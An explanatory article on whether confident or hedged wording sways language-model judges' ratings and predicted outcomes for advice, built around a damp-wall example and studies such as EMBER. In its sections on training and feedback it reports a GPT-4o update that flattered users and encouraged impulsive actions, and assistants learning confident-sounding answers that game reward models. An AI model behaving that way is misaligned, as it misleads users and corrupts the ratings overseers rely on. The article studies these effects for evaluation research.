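# How confident, fluent or authoritative wording affects the outcomes that language-model judges predict for advice

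## Language-model judges, surface cues and outcome predictions

A language-model judge is a language model that scores an answer, chooses between answers, or predicts what an answer will lead to. Developers use these judges to compare chat assistants and to produce ratings for training them. Many of the judged answers are advice, which can be cautious or confident, short or long, and may or may not name an expert. These features may change the judge's score, and may also change its prediction of what will happen to a person who takes the advice.

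Take a user who has a damp patch on a bedroom wall and asks an assistant what to do. The assistant recommends sealing paint, and it could do so in any of these ways:

- Hedged: "I think sealing paint could probably fix this. You might brush two coats onto the inside of the wall."
- Assertive: "Sealing paint will fix this. Brush two coats onto the inside of the wall."
- Assertive, with an authority: "Sealing paint will fix this, and the National Damp Standards Board recommends it. Brush two coats onto the inside of the wall."

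The first version has four hedges, or phrases that signal uncertainty. The second has none, and the third adds an invented board. All three versions call for two coats of the same paint on the same wall. Whether the wall dries out depends on where the water comes from. Paint may be all the wall needs if the leak behind the patch has already stopped, but if a gutter outside still spills onto the brickwork, the paint will hide the patch for a while and then blister.

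### Questions to put to a judge

Anyone who hands this advice to a judge has to hand over a question with it, and there are several to choose from.

| Question | Form of the answer | Kind of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Is this advice correct? | Yes or no, or a score | Pointwise |
| How helpful is it, from 1 to 10? | A score | Pointwise |
| Which of these two versions is better? | One of the two, or a tie | Pairwise |
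| If the user does this, how likely is the wall to be dry in a year? | A probability | Outcome prediction |
| The user does this. What happens next? | A described event | Outcome prediction, from a simulator |

In a pointwise judgment the judge scores one answer by itself, and in a pairwise judgment it picks the better of two. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name and described the trade-off between the two forms. Pairwise comparison becomes laborious with many assistants, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of assistants. Single scores can miss small differences, and they are likely to shift more than comparisons do when a developer changes the judge model.

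Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in their survey, *LLMs-as-Judges*, that a judge's scores may not match its choices in side-by-side comparisons. A judge can give one answer a 5 and another a 4, and still not prefer the first when it sees them together. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines each judgment as a random draw, so the same question, answers, prompt and settings can produce different verdicts on different runs.

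When a judge scores only the assertive version of the damp-wall advice, it has no hedged version for comparison that would show how much of the score comes from the wording. A judge given both versions has almost nothing but wording to distinguish them, so it either declares a tie or chooses on style or something even less relevant, such as which version came first. If the prompt forbids ties, the judge is almost certain to favour one wording, but its choice is little evidence of how strong the preference is.

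The questions in the last two rows of the table call for an outcome prediction, which is an estimate of what happens after the user acts, given as a probability, a value or a described event. An outcome simulator is a language model that writes or samples the consequences of a user's decision. A developer can run it twenty times on the painted wall and use the share of accounts in which the wall ends up dry as a probability. Both questions are conditional on the user following the advice, which researchers call adherence. Without this condition, a forecast for the wall would also depend on whether the user paints, and an assertive message might well persuade more people to do so. The condition rules out persuasion as an explanation for a difference between the forecasts.

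### Surface cues and substance

The substance of advice is its claims and the action it recommends. A surface cue is a feature of presentation that can change without changing that substance. Common examples are assertiveness, length, formatting and a named authority. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) classes most of these as superficial quality, meaning traits of language that are associated with an impression of competence but need not reflect how well an answer does its task. It separates them from the order in which a judge sees two answers, which is part of the comparison's layout and would not change if the advice were reworded. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes an answer's style, or manner, from its format, which is its arrangement into lists, headings and line breaks. Both are surface cues as defined here.

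The style effect is the change in a score or an outcome prediction when only surface cues change. Measuring it requires at least two versions of the same content. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) builds such a benchmark for scientific ideas, using versions of each idea that differ only in presentation. Its judges rate the ideas but do not predict what would happen if someone acted on them. A test of the damp wall would need the same controlled wording and a question about outcomes.

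Cues are harder to separate from substance than the definitions suggest. An assistant that writes "probably" may be honestly reporting a doubt it has some reason to hold, so a judge that lowers its forecast a little for the hedged version is not obviously wrong. Similarly, a recommendation from a real standards board would be evidence about the paint, but a bare name that the judge cannot check adds little evidence.

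Whether a judge should rate assertive advice higher also depends on the question it is asked. Lambert holds that the style of information is crucial to how people learn from it, and a tired user may get more from two plain instructions than from two sentences full of qualifications. On that view, a higher helpfulness score for the assertive version could be right. It is harder to justify a prediction that the same paint is more likely to keep the same wall dry because the assistant left out "I think".

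### How ratings compare and train assistants

The simplest use of a judge is to compare two assistants. A developer gives both the same questions, has the judge pick the better answer to each, and counts the wins. Zheng and colleagues proposed strong language models for this work because human evaluation, which they treated as the gold standard, was slow and expensive. In their prompt for comparing two answers, they told the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the answers' length and order and the assistants' names. They did not tell it to disregard confident wording or to consider what happens to the user afterwards.

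OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training loop in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals assess, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known version of this loop, the ratings originally come from people. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model, the assistant, to follow instructions. They then ask people to choose between answers to the same prompt, and use those choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to produce more of the kind of answer that scores well.

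The standard reward model gives each answer a single score, r. It treats the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a chance of about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula doesn't include raters' reasons for their choices. If raters pick the assertive paint advice over the hedged version somewhat more often than not, the reward model can learn to score assertive text higher in general. The assistant can then learn to write assertively regardless of the facts, such as whether a gutter is leaking. Lambert describes this kind of problem as over-optimization, in which training keeps raising the score after real quality has stopped rising with it, and gives the example of verbose, confident-sounding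 answers that score well without being more helpful.

In Lambert's account, an "outcome reward model" predicts whether an answer is correct, typically for problems with a checkable solution. The name can be confusing because the model does not predict what happens to a person who relies on the answer.

Developers can also save money by replacing the human raters with a language-model judge, a practice known as AI feedback. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at about a dollar or more in 2026, and one from a strong model at less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, the textbook describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, and model-made data as less noisy but more biased. A group of human raters may include some who like assured prose and others who distrust it, while a single model judge that favors it will do so in every comparison.

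### From approval to consequences

Most of these ratings come almost immediately after the answer. The user with the damp wall can press a thumbs-up button within a minute, but will not know for months whether the paint worked. The delay hardly matters for a sum or a short piece of code, because the user can check the result on the spot. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that training on immediate preference fails when the answer people want to hear differs from the one that serves them, as it often does with personal decisions and long-term goals. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *RLHS* that the usefulness of an assistant's output lies in its real-world consequences, which result from the decisions a user makes after reading it.

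The argument gained weight after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that such feedback can favor agreeable answers and that the update's combined changes had weakened the main signal limiting this tendency. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, conceded that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company aimed to improve its measures of long-term, real-world usefulness, beyond whether a user liked an answer in the moment.

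Clicks have other weaknesses as a guide to advice. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving chat models in live use, reports a decision not to train directly on predicted thumbs-up. One reason was that users often skip the button when an assistant asks a clarifying question and press it when they get a concrete answer. The best first reply to the damp wall may well be a question about the gutter, and a model trained on clicks would learn to leave it out. Written reactions also need careful interpretation. The scoring prompt in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) instructs a model not to treat thanks for the effort, or silence, as a clear verdict on the result.

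Anderson and colleagues point out that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation changed what a user did or solved the underlying problem. Finding out requires follow-up, and the resulting data are sparse, arrive late and reflect other events as well as the advice. If a user asked how to treat a damp wall, for example, it may still be wet because they stopped after one coat.

Some developers now ask models to predict consequences because a prediction is available immediately. In reinforcement learning, a world model predicts the results of an agent's actions so that the agent can plan or learn without actually taking them. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes language models in this role, including one system for automated research that uses predicted results as training rewards. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) examines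 a language model as a simulator in which an agent tests its plans before acting. For advice to people, the most similar method is Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation, in which a model simulates the user's decision and its result before an evaluator gives a rating.

*UtilityBench* (2026) has judges imagine an ordinary adult relying on a definite but wrong answer, then pick the questions for which the plausible harm would be greatest and least. Because the judges compare questions rather than wordings, the results cannot show whether an answer's style affects the harm they predict.

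Forecasting the outcome this way removes the need to wait for it, but the forecaster may still see the assistant's original wording. Whatever leads judges of helpfulness to favor assertive text could also lead a judge of outcomes to predict that the painted wall will be drier.

### Style effect, general optimism and overconfidence

If a judge reads the assertive paint advice and wrongly gives the wall an excellent chance of being dry in a year, the mistake can have more than one cause.

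If the judge responded to the wording, it would have given a lower figure for the hedged version of the same advice. The difference between the two figures is the style effect, and a researcher can measure it without waiting to learn whether the advice worked.

The judge may instead overestimate how often advice works, however it is worded. If it gives every version of the advice an 80 percent chance of success, and only half of such walls dry out, wording has no effect on its forecasts, but they are still 30 percentage points too high. Detecting this requires records of what happened to real walls. A judge can also overestimate the success of assertive advice and underestimate that of hedged advice, yet be right on average.

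*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) calls a judge overconfident when the confidence it expresses in its own verdicts is systematically higher than its accuracy supports, and calibrated when the two match. If a judge reports 95 percent certainty each time it picks the better of two answers, but picks correctly 70 percent of the time, it is overconfident even if style does not affect its choices. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that an automatic filter built on such a judge keeps flawed answers and discards good ones.

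The word "confident" is ambiguous here because it can describe the assistant's prose or the judge's certainty, and a judge can give very assertive advice a low score with high certainty. Overconfident predictions can also be pessimistic. If a judge gives the wall a 5 percent chance of drying when half of such walls dry, its prediction is both far too certain and far too pessimistic.

The two biases need different corrections. Subtracting 30 points from every forecast would correct the optimistic judge in the example above, but it wouldn't correct a judge that favors assertive wording, because that judge's forecasts for the hedged and assertive versions of the wall advice would still differ by the same amount.

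## How the wording of advice could change a predicted outcome

A forecast for the damp wall can simply assume that the user paints it. A developer who wants to know what a message will do in practice has to drop that assumption, since some users will read the advice and leave the wall alone. The predicted value of the message is then an average over what the user might do:

predicted value = P(user follows) × value if followed + P(user does not follow) × value if not followed

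Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation depends on probabilities, written P, and values, which are numbers that measure how well things turn out for the user.

Assertive wording can enter this sum by three routes:

- **Adherence.** The wording makes the user more likely to follow the advice.
- **Evidence.** Advisers who know their subject may write more assertively, so the wording is a reason to think the advice is right.
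- **Unwarranted optimism.** The wording raises the judge's forecast by more than the evidence supports.

A judge that allows for adherence and evidence in the right amounts is doing its job. Unwarranted optimism is always an error.

### A worked example

Suppose that sealing paint works on 40 percent of walls like this one. A dry wall counts as +1 and not trying counts as 0. A failure counts as −1, because the user has paid for the paint and the leak has had more time to soak the plaster. Following the advice is then worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2, so the average user would do better not to buy the paint.

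Suppose also that 50 percent of users follow the hedged message and 80 percent follow the assertive one. The expected value of the hedged message is 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.10, and that of the assertive message is 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16. The assertive wording does more harm because more people take a bad bet, so an accurate judge would predict a lower value for it.

If the assertive wording also raises the judge's estimate of success from 0.4 to 0.7, the value if followed becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The judge then predicts 0.8 × 0.4 = +0.32 for a message whose true value is −0.16. The judge's forecast of adherence is exactly right, but the higher adherence makes the final error bigger because it multiplies a value with the wrong sign.

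A researcher who saw only the two predictions, −0.10 for the hedged message and +0.32 for the assertive one, would measure a style effect of 0.42. That figure combines a fall of 0.06 from adherence and a rise of 0.48 from the inflated chance of success, so it understates the inflation. If the researcher tells the judge to assume that the user follows the advice, adherence no longer affects the predictions, which become −0.2 and +0.4.

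Higher adherence helps only if following the advice is better than what users would otherwise do. The change in value equals the change in adherence multiplied by the difference in value between following and not following. If paint worked on 70 percent of walls, the same rise in adherence would raise the true value by 0.12. If users who ignore the paint advice tend to call a roofer, and this is worth +0.3 on average, the assertive message lowers the true value by 0.15 instead of 0.06.

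### Assertive wording as evidence

How much a judge should raise its estimate when it reads an assertive answer depends on how often the adviser writes assertively when right and when wrong. Suppose an adviser uses assertive wording in 80 percent of right advice and 60 percent of wrong advice. If 40 out of 100 recommendations to use sealing paint are right, then 32 of the right ones and 36 of the 60 wrong ones are assertive. An assertive recommendation is therefore right 32 times in 68, or about 47 percent of the time, so the judge should raise its estimate from 0.4 to about 0.47.

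The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of this evidence, is 80/60, or 1.33. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of success by this ratio, raising them from 0.67 (2 to 3) to 0.89, which is again a probability of 0.47. A probability of 0.7 would require odds of 2.33, and so a likelihood ratio of 3.5. An adviser who wrote assertively in 80 percent of right cases would have to do so in only 23 percent of wrong ones, rather than 60. Even a ratio of 1.5 would only raise the estimate to 0.5, where painting breaks even.

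This adviser's hedges also help predict whether the advice is right. Of the 32 hedged recommendations, 8 are right, so a hedge should lower the estimate to 25 percent. A judge given the adviser's record could assign the assertive version a 47 percent chance of being right and the hedged version 25 percent without being biased. A style effect therefore doesn't prove that a judge has made an error until someone has established how well the wording predicts whether the advice is right.

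If an assistant is always assertive, its wording is no evidence of whether its advice is right. Right and wrong advice are equally likely to be worded assertively, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 0.4. Training on ratings that favor assertive text can produce such an assistant. A judge that learned the 1.33 ratio from human writing would still apply it to this assistant's advice, where it no longer holds.

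Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers can judge a model's accuracy from its ordinary explanations. Participants read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was correct. When the researchers compared pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, participants had rated the correct one higher about 59 to 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the correct answer 75 to 78 percent of the time. These probabilities therefore contained usable information about accuracy that readers did not get from the prose.

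The same researchers had the models write explanations with different degrees of certainty, then kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal probability. In those cases, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are now old, but the result shows that a developer can influence how much evidence an assistant's wording provides.

### How people respond to confident advice

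The rise in adherence from 0.5 to 0.8 was an assumption, but research on human advisers gives some reason to expect a rise. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who estimated the chances that various stocks would go up. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), two thirds would rather have hired that adviser, although both had been right about the same number of stocks.

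Price and Stone attribute the preference to a confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. But their advisers expressed confidence through the probabilities they gave. An adviser who puts a stock's chances at 95 percent instead of 70 has made a different forecast, so the students were responding to the content of the advice as well as the confidence it expressed.

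Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) note in *Cheap talk and credibility* that confidence and accuracy went together in many earlier studies, so people who trusted the confident adviser may have been reasoning well. The experiment therefore varied confidence and accuracy independently. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs, received an estimate from an adviser who sounded either very sure or unsure, and could then revise their guesses. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the adviser's estimate, from 0 for no movement to 1 for adopting it outright.

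When participants never learned whether the adviser had been right, they moved 0.93 of the way toward confident advisers and 0.60 of the way toward unsure ones, and the advisers' accuracy made no difference. When they could pay to find out, the figures were 0.77 and 0.54. Confidence also discouraged people from checking, as 35 percent of those with a confident adviser ever paid for feedback, compared with 53 percent of those with an unsure one. With free feedback after every photograph, the effect of confidence was no longer statistically significant, and participants followed the accurate advisers. They also gave the lowest credibility ratings to confident advisers who were repeatedly wrong.

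The user with the damp wall is much more like the participants without feedback, since the paint may take months to fail. Even so, not everyone takes confidence as a sign of knowledge. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found limits to the effect of persuasive wording in a setting with regular feedback. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, report that people inclined to reflective thinking see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation itself is highly certain.

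Marusich and colleagues gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. People followed the predictions more often when they also saw a neutral explanation, but more persuasive language did not increase this further, as the researchers had expected it would. Much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions, and their overall accuracy did not change. Participants learned after each choice whether they had been right, and this feedback may have limited the influence of the language, as it did in Sah and colleagues' study.

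Steyvers and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how language models' own expressions of certainty affect what readers believe. They had models begin explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and each step up in certainty clearly raised readers' estimates of how likely the answer was to be right. Some of the less certain explanations also gave reasons for doubt, so they differed in content as well as wording. But the researchers included a version with only the answer and the statement of certainty, which comes close to changing the wording alone.

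Length alone also increased readers' trust: they believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers. But the extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They scored 54 percent on this with long explanations and 57 percent with bare answers, a difference too small to show that either was better.

A reader can believe an answer without deciding to act on it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. Adherence to advice is a form of reliance. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health information, found that warnings about the risks of language models lowered people's trust in the models but not their confidence in their decisions about when to rely on them.

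Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found a similar split. They showed 800 people a model's verdict on a moral scenario, with an explanation that often contained a deliberate error. They substituted words to make the tone hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). Compared with the neutral tone, the confident tone cut the odds that a reader reported an error by about 39 percent, but it had almost no effect on agreement with the verdict or on reported trust. For the damp wall, this suggests that confident wording could do harm that adherence rates don't measure, because a user who was going to paint anyway may be less likely to notice that the assistant never asked about the gutter.

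Larger effects appear when a model can argue back. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz for money while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade. Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude promoted 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for human persuaders. When the promoted answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7 and 35.4 percent. After analysing the texts, the researchers suggested that Claude's advantage came from expressing more conviction. That is plausible, but Claude and the human persuaders differed in many other ways, and the researchers did not vary conviction by itself.

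### Hedges that track mistakes

Assertive wording may make people follow bad advice, but whether more hedging helps depends on where the hedges go. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows this with recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece, then an AI picks one and places it. Most of the 210 participants could not see the board and had to decide from the AI's message whether to accept the move. The move was the same in every version.

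| AI's message | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 79% |
| With a description of the chosen piece | 57% | 79% |
| With the description, and hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| With the description, and hedges where the AI's own uncertainty was high | 50% | 60% |

The original messages did not help participants tell good moves from bad ones. A precise description of the piece helped a good deal, because participants could compare it with the instruction. Hedges helped further when the researchers, who knew which moves were wrong, added them only to those moves. No real assistant has that knowledge, so another version added hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its mistakes. Compared with descriptions alone, these hedges lowered acceptance of correct moves from 79 to 60 percent, but acceptance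 of wrong moves only from 57 to 50 percent.

A judge is likewise justified in predicting a worse outcome for hedged advice to the extent that the assistant hedges more when it is wrong. If the assistant's hedging is almost unrelated to whether it is wrong, it can still make people less likely to follow the advice, which does the most harm when the advice is good.

### When a hedge changes the advice

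Some cautious phrases include advice the user can act on. Suppose the assistant recommends a paint for a damp wall and adds, "If the damp returns, look for a leak." This sounds like a hedge because it raises the possibility that the paint may fail, but it also gives the user a plan if it does. Without it, the user might repaint the wall and live with the damp for another winter.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that the extra instruction leads users to find the leak early, which changes the value of a failure from −1 to −0.4. The expected value of following the advice is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.4) = +0.16 instead of −0.2. The advice has gone from harmful to useful, although the paint is no more likely to work. A judge that predicts a better outcome for the cautious version is right, and a researcher who treated the added sentence as only a change of style would wrongly record that prediction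 as bias.

When real pieces of advice differ in wording, they tend to differ in the action they recommend too. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four language models' answers with the top-rated human replies to 11,565 posts on a Reddit relationship-advice forum. In the 153 posts where the community agreed most strongly that the person should leave, often because of abuse or threats to safety, the models recommended leaving about half as often as the human replies did. They also hedged more. If a judge predicted better outcomes for the human replies, the reason might be their firmer tone, or that they more often told people in danger to leave. Comparing the replies as written cannot separate these explanations, and neither can comparing an assertive assistant with a cautious one on everyday questions.

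### Conditions for a fair test

A test of whether wording alone changes a predicted outcome has to hold the advised action fixed, and several other things with it.

- Every version tells the user to do the same things in the same order, including what to do if the first step fails.
- Every version states the same facts and reasons. Unless length is the cue under test, the versions are also about equally long.
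- The prompt says what the user did, such as brushing on two coats as instructed. If the researcher also wants to know about adherence, that is a separate question.
- Right and wrong advice both appear in every wording, so that the wording carries no hidden information about which is which.
- The judge sees one version at a time, in separate conversations, and answers several times.
- The judge predicts what happens to the user instead of scoring the advice.

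Rewriting an answer to sound more assertive can easily change its meaning, so someone should check that the versions still give the same advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful example of such a check, although it did not study confident wording. The researchers wrote replies to everyday dilemmas that combined each of two recommendations with each of two reasons. Annotators who did not know the intended labels identified the decision each reply recommended and the value behind it, and had to get both right at least 85 percent of the time. In a test of the damp-wall advice, annotators could read each version and list what it tells the user to do. If their lists differ between the hedged and assertive versions, the researcher has changed the advice as well as the wording.

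In the study by Poelitz and colleagues, messages with and without hedges differed in length by only about two words on average, so length could hardly explain the difference in how people responded.

If the judge in such a test has learned that assertive advisers are right somewhat more often, it can reasonably predict a better outcome for the assertive version, unless the prompt shows that the wording has nothing to do with whether the advice is right. The researcher can therefore state in the prompt that an editor rewrote the same recommendation in several tones. Any remaining difference between the forecasts is then an error. Alternatively, the researcher can leave this information out and check the forecasts against the assistant's record. With the record in the example above, a rise from 0.40 to 0.47 for the assertive version would be correct, and a rise to 0.70 would be 23 percentage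 points too high.

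## Experiments on confident and hedged answers

Researchers have mostly tested confident wording on factual questions, where they already know the right verdict. They take an answer such as a name or a date, add "I am certain" or "I'm not sure", and ask a judge whether each version is correct. If the phrase does not change the factual content, any change in the verdict comes from the wording. These experiments control well for content, but the judges grade answers rather than predict what would happen to someone who relied on them.

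### EMBER

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, built a benchmark called EMBER. Its first part has 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave to trivia-style questions, with a human verdict on each. GPT-4o wrote two more versions of every answer, one with a phrase expressing confidence and one with a hedge, and the researchers corrected about 2 percent of these by hand. They used the 20 most common phrases of each kind in language models' writing, in proportion to how often models use them.

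The judge received the question, a reference answer and one version of the candidate answer, and could reply only yes or no. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's 844 correct answers that each judge accepted. The last column gives the verdict switch rate for hedges, which is the percentage of these answers on which the judge's verdict changed, in either direction, when the hedge was added.

| Judge | Neutral | With a phrase of confidence | Hedged | Verdict switch rate |
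|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 19.8 |

The paper describes GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that favored answers with added phrases. This looks like a mistake, because that judge's results for right and wrong answers seem to be swapped in the main table. The row above agrees with the paper's separate results for its two sets of questions.

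All five judges accepted neutral answers most often and hedged answers least often. Adding "I am confident" to a right answer did not make the judges more likely to accept it, and two of them accepted it less often, by nearly five points. A plain statement already sounds sure, and some of the additions are odd English, such as five seconds being "very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for other cues. Those meant to lower a score lowered GPT-4.1's scores, while those meant to raise it had almost no effect, even under strict grading that left plenty of room for scores to rise.

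Hedges also made most judges reject more wrong answers. Llama-3-8B accepted 53 percent of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were worded neutrally and 13 percent when they were hedged. GPT-4o accepted 18 and 11 percent. The hedge therefore mainly made judges stricter with all answers, and since most of the answers were right, the added strictness caused more errors than it prevented. GPT-4o's overall accuracy on GPT-4's answers fell from 91 to 76 percent.

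Some of EMBER's hedges are very strong. "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "Seems unlikely" and "I don't know" make up about a fifth of them, and a judge could reasonably refuse full credit to an answer that opens with such a strong disclaimer. Milder phrases like the "I think" and "probably" in the damp-wall advice are not among the 20 hedges, so the benchmark may overstate how much they would lower a judge's rating.

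The second part of EMBER has 823 pairs of answers to instructions, one right and one wrong. The researchers tested all nine combinations of neutral, confident and hedged wording, showed every pair in both orders, and gave the judge no reference answer. GPT-4o picked the right answer 93.3 percent of the time when both were neutral, and 88.3 percent when the right answer was hedged. When the wrong answer also had a confident phrase, GPT-4o picked the right one 90.3 percent of the time, so the phrase made it slightly less likely to pick the wrong answer. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern with larger changes. It picked the right answer 77.0 percent of the time when both were neutral, 46.8 percent when the right answer was hedged, and 52.2 percent when the wrong answer was also confident.

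The researchers also had Llama-3-70B compare ordinary answers from a stronger GPT model and a weaker one, where either or both answers could be right. The stronger model won 58.6 percent of the comparisons. When the researchers added hedges to its answers, it won 22.8 percent.

Letting the judge reason first had mixed results. In the pairs, Llama-3-70B lost 16.5 points when the right answer was hedged, but 7.7 when it reasoned first. On GPT-4's right answers, judged one at a time, reasoning first increased the loss from 3.0 points to 13.6.

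### A penalty that came from bad templates

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tried to extend EMBER's finding to other languages but ended with a narrower claim. Their only judge was GPT-4o-mini, which was again given a reference answer. In a pilot built from five questions, it accepted 19 of 20 right answers (95 percent) when they were worded assertively and 12 of 20 (60 percent) when they were hedged. When the researchers read the errors, they found that some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous enough for the judge to misread.

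They rewrote the templates in simpler language and built a much larger test, with 320 questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English). Each question has a right and a wrong answer in both styles, which makes 5,120 items. The judge now accepted 99.84 percent of the assertive right answers and 99.92 percent of the hedged ones. Seven of its ten errors arose because the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon.

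EMBER is entirely in English, so faulty Hindi cannot explain its results. The two studies used different judges and questions, and Datta and Baitalik used milder hedges, putting phrases like "I think" or "probably" in front of a short answer. Any of these differences could explain why GPT-4o lost 19 points and GPT-4o-mini lost none.

The researchers then showed the judge two answers to the same question and asked which was more correct, with a tie allowed.

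| Pair | Assertive wins | Hedged wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer right, assertive answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge almost never declared a tie when both answers were right, although it had accepted both styles at the same rate. It readily declared ties when both were wrong. When only one answer was wrong, the preference for assertive wording almost disappeared. Datta and Baitalik suggest that the assertive answer wins partly because its form is closer to that of a short reference answer. They do not claim that the judge disfavors hedged answers in general.

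### Why comparisons magnify a small preference

Suppose a judge would rate the assertive advice about the damp wall 7.3 and the hedged version 7.1 if it could use decimals. On a whole-number scale, both get a 7. If the judge is instead asked which is better, and it is consistent, it picks the assertive version every time, whether the gap is 0.2 or 2. The 1,276 wins out of 1,280 therefore show that GPT-4o-mini's preference is consistent, but not how strong it is. The third row of the table shows that the preference is weak, since a difference in correctness outweighs it nearly every time.

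*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B's scores conflicted with its own side-by-side choices on 23 percent of pairs. The paper attributes much of the conflict to five-point scales, on which answers of somewhat different quality get the same score.

Rounding may not be the only cause. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Comparative Trap* that comparing two answers draws the judge's attention to their most visible differences, even if those have little to do with the task. They used pairs in which the worse answer looks polished but does not follow the instruction. GPT-4o-mini identified the better answer 78 percent of the time when it scored each one separately and 68 percent of the time when it compared them. The researchers read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong choices, and in 64 of them it had correctly described the flaws of the answer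 it chose.

Comparison also has advantages. On ordinary answers not designed to mislead, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human preferences 67 percent of the time when it compared two answers and 62 percent when it scored them one at a time. A second answer gives the judge a standard for the first, which helps when the visible differences between them reflect real differences in quality.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how assertiveness affects judges when they score answers separately and when they compare two answers directly. The judges were four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. In one experiment, two answers followed the same formatting instructions equally well, and the judges had to consider only those instructions. When scoring separately, the judges gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93 percent of pairs, depending on the judge.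 In direct comparisons, they declared a tie only 2 to 7 percent of the time.

Their other experiment used open-ended questions with no reference answer. The researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had a language model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive tone without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. The preference flipped in 35.5 percent of cases when the judge compared the answers directly, and in 9.0 percent when the judge scored each answer separately and the researchers derived the preference from the scores.

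Assertiveness may not explain all of those flips. Rewrites that made the losing answer wordier flipped 35.2 percent of comparisons, and rewrites that made it more flattering flipped 34.9 percent. Three quite different changes of tone had nearly the same effect, which suggests that being rewritten by a capable model helped an answer whatever the tone. The experiment did not include a neutral rewrite, which would have shown how much. The contrast between comparisons and scores is better supported, because both used the same rewrites.

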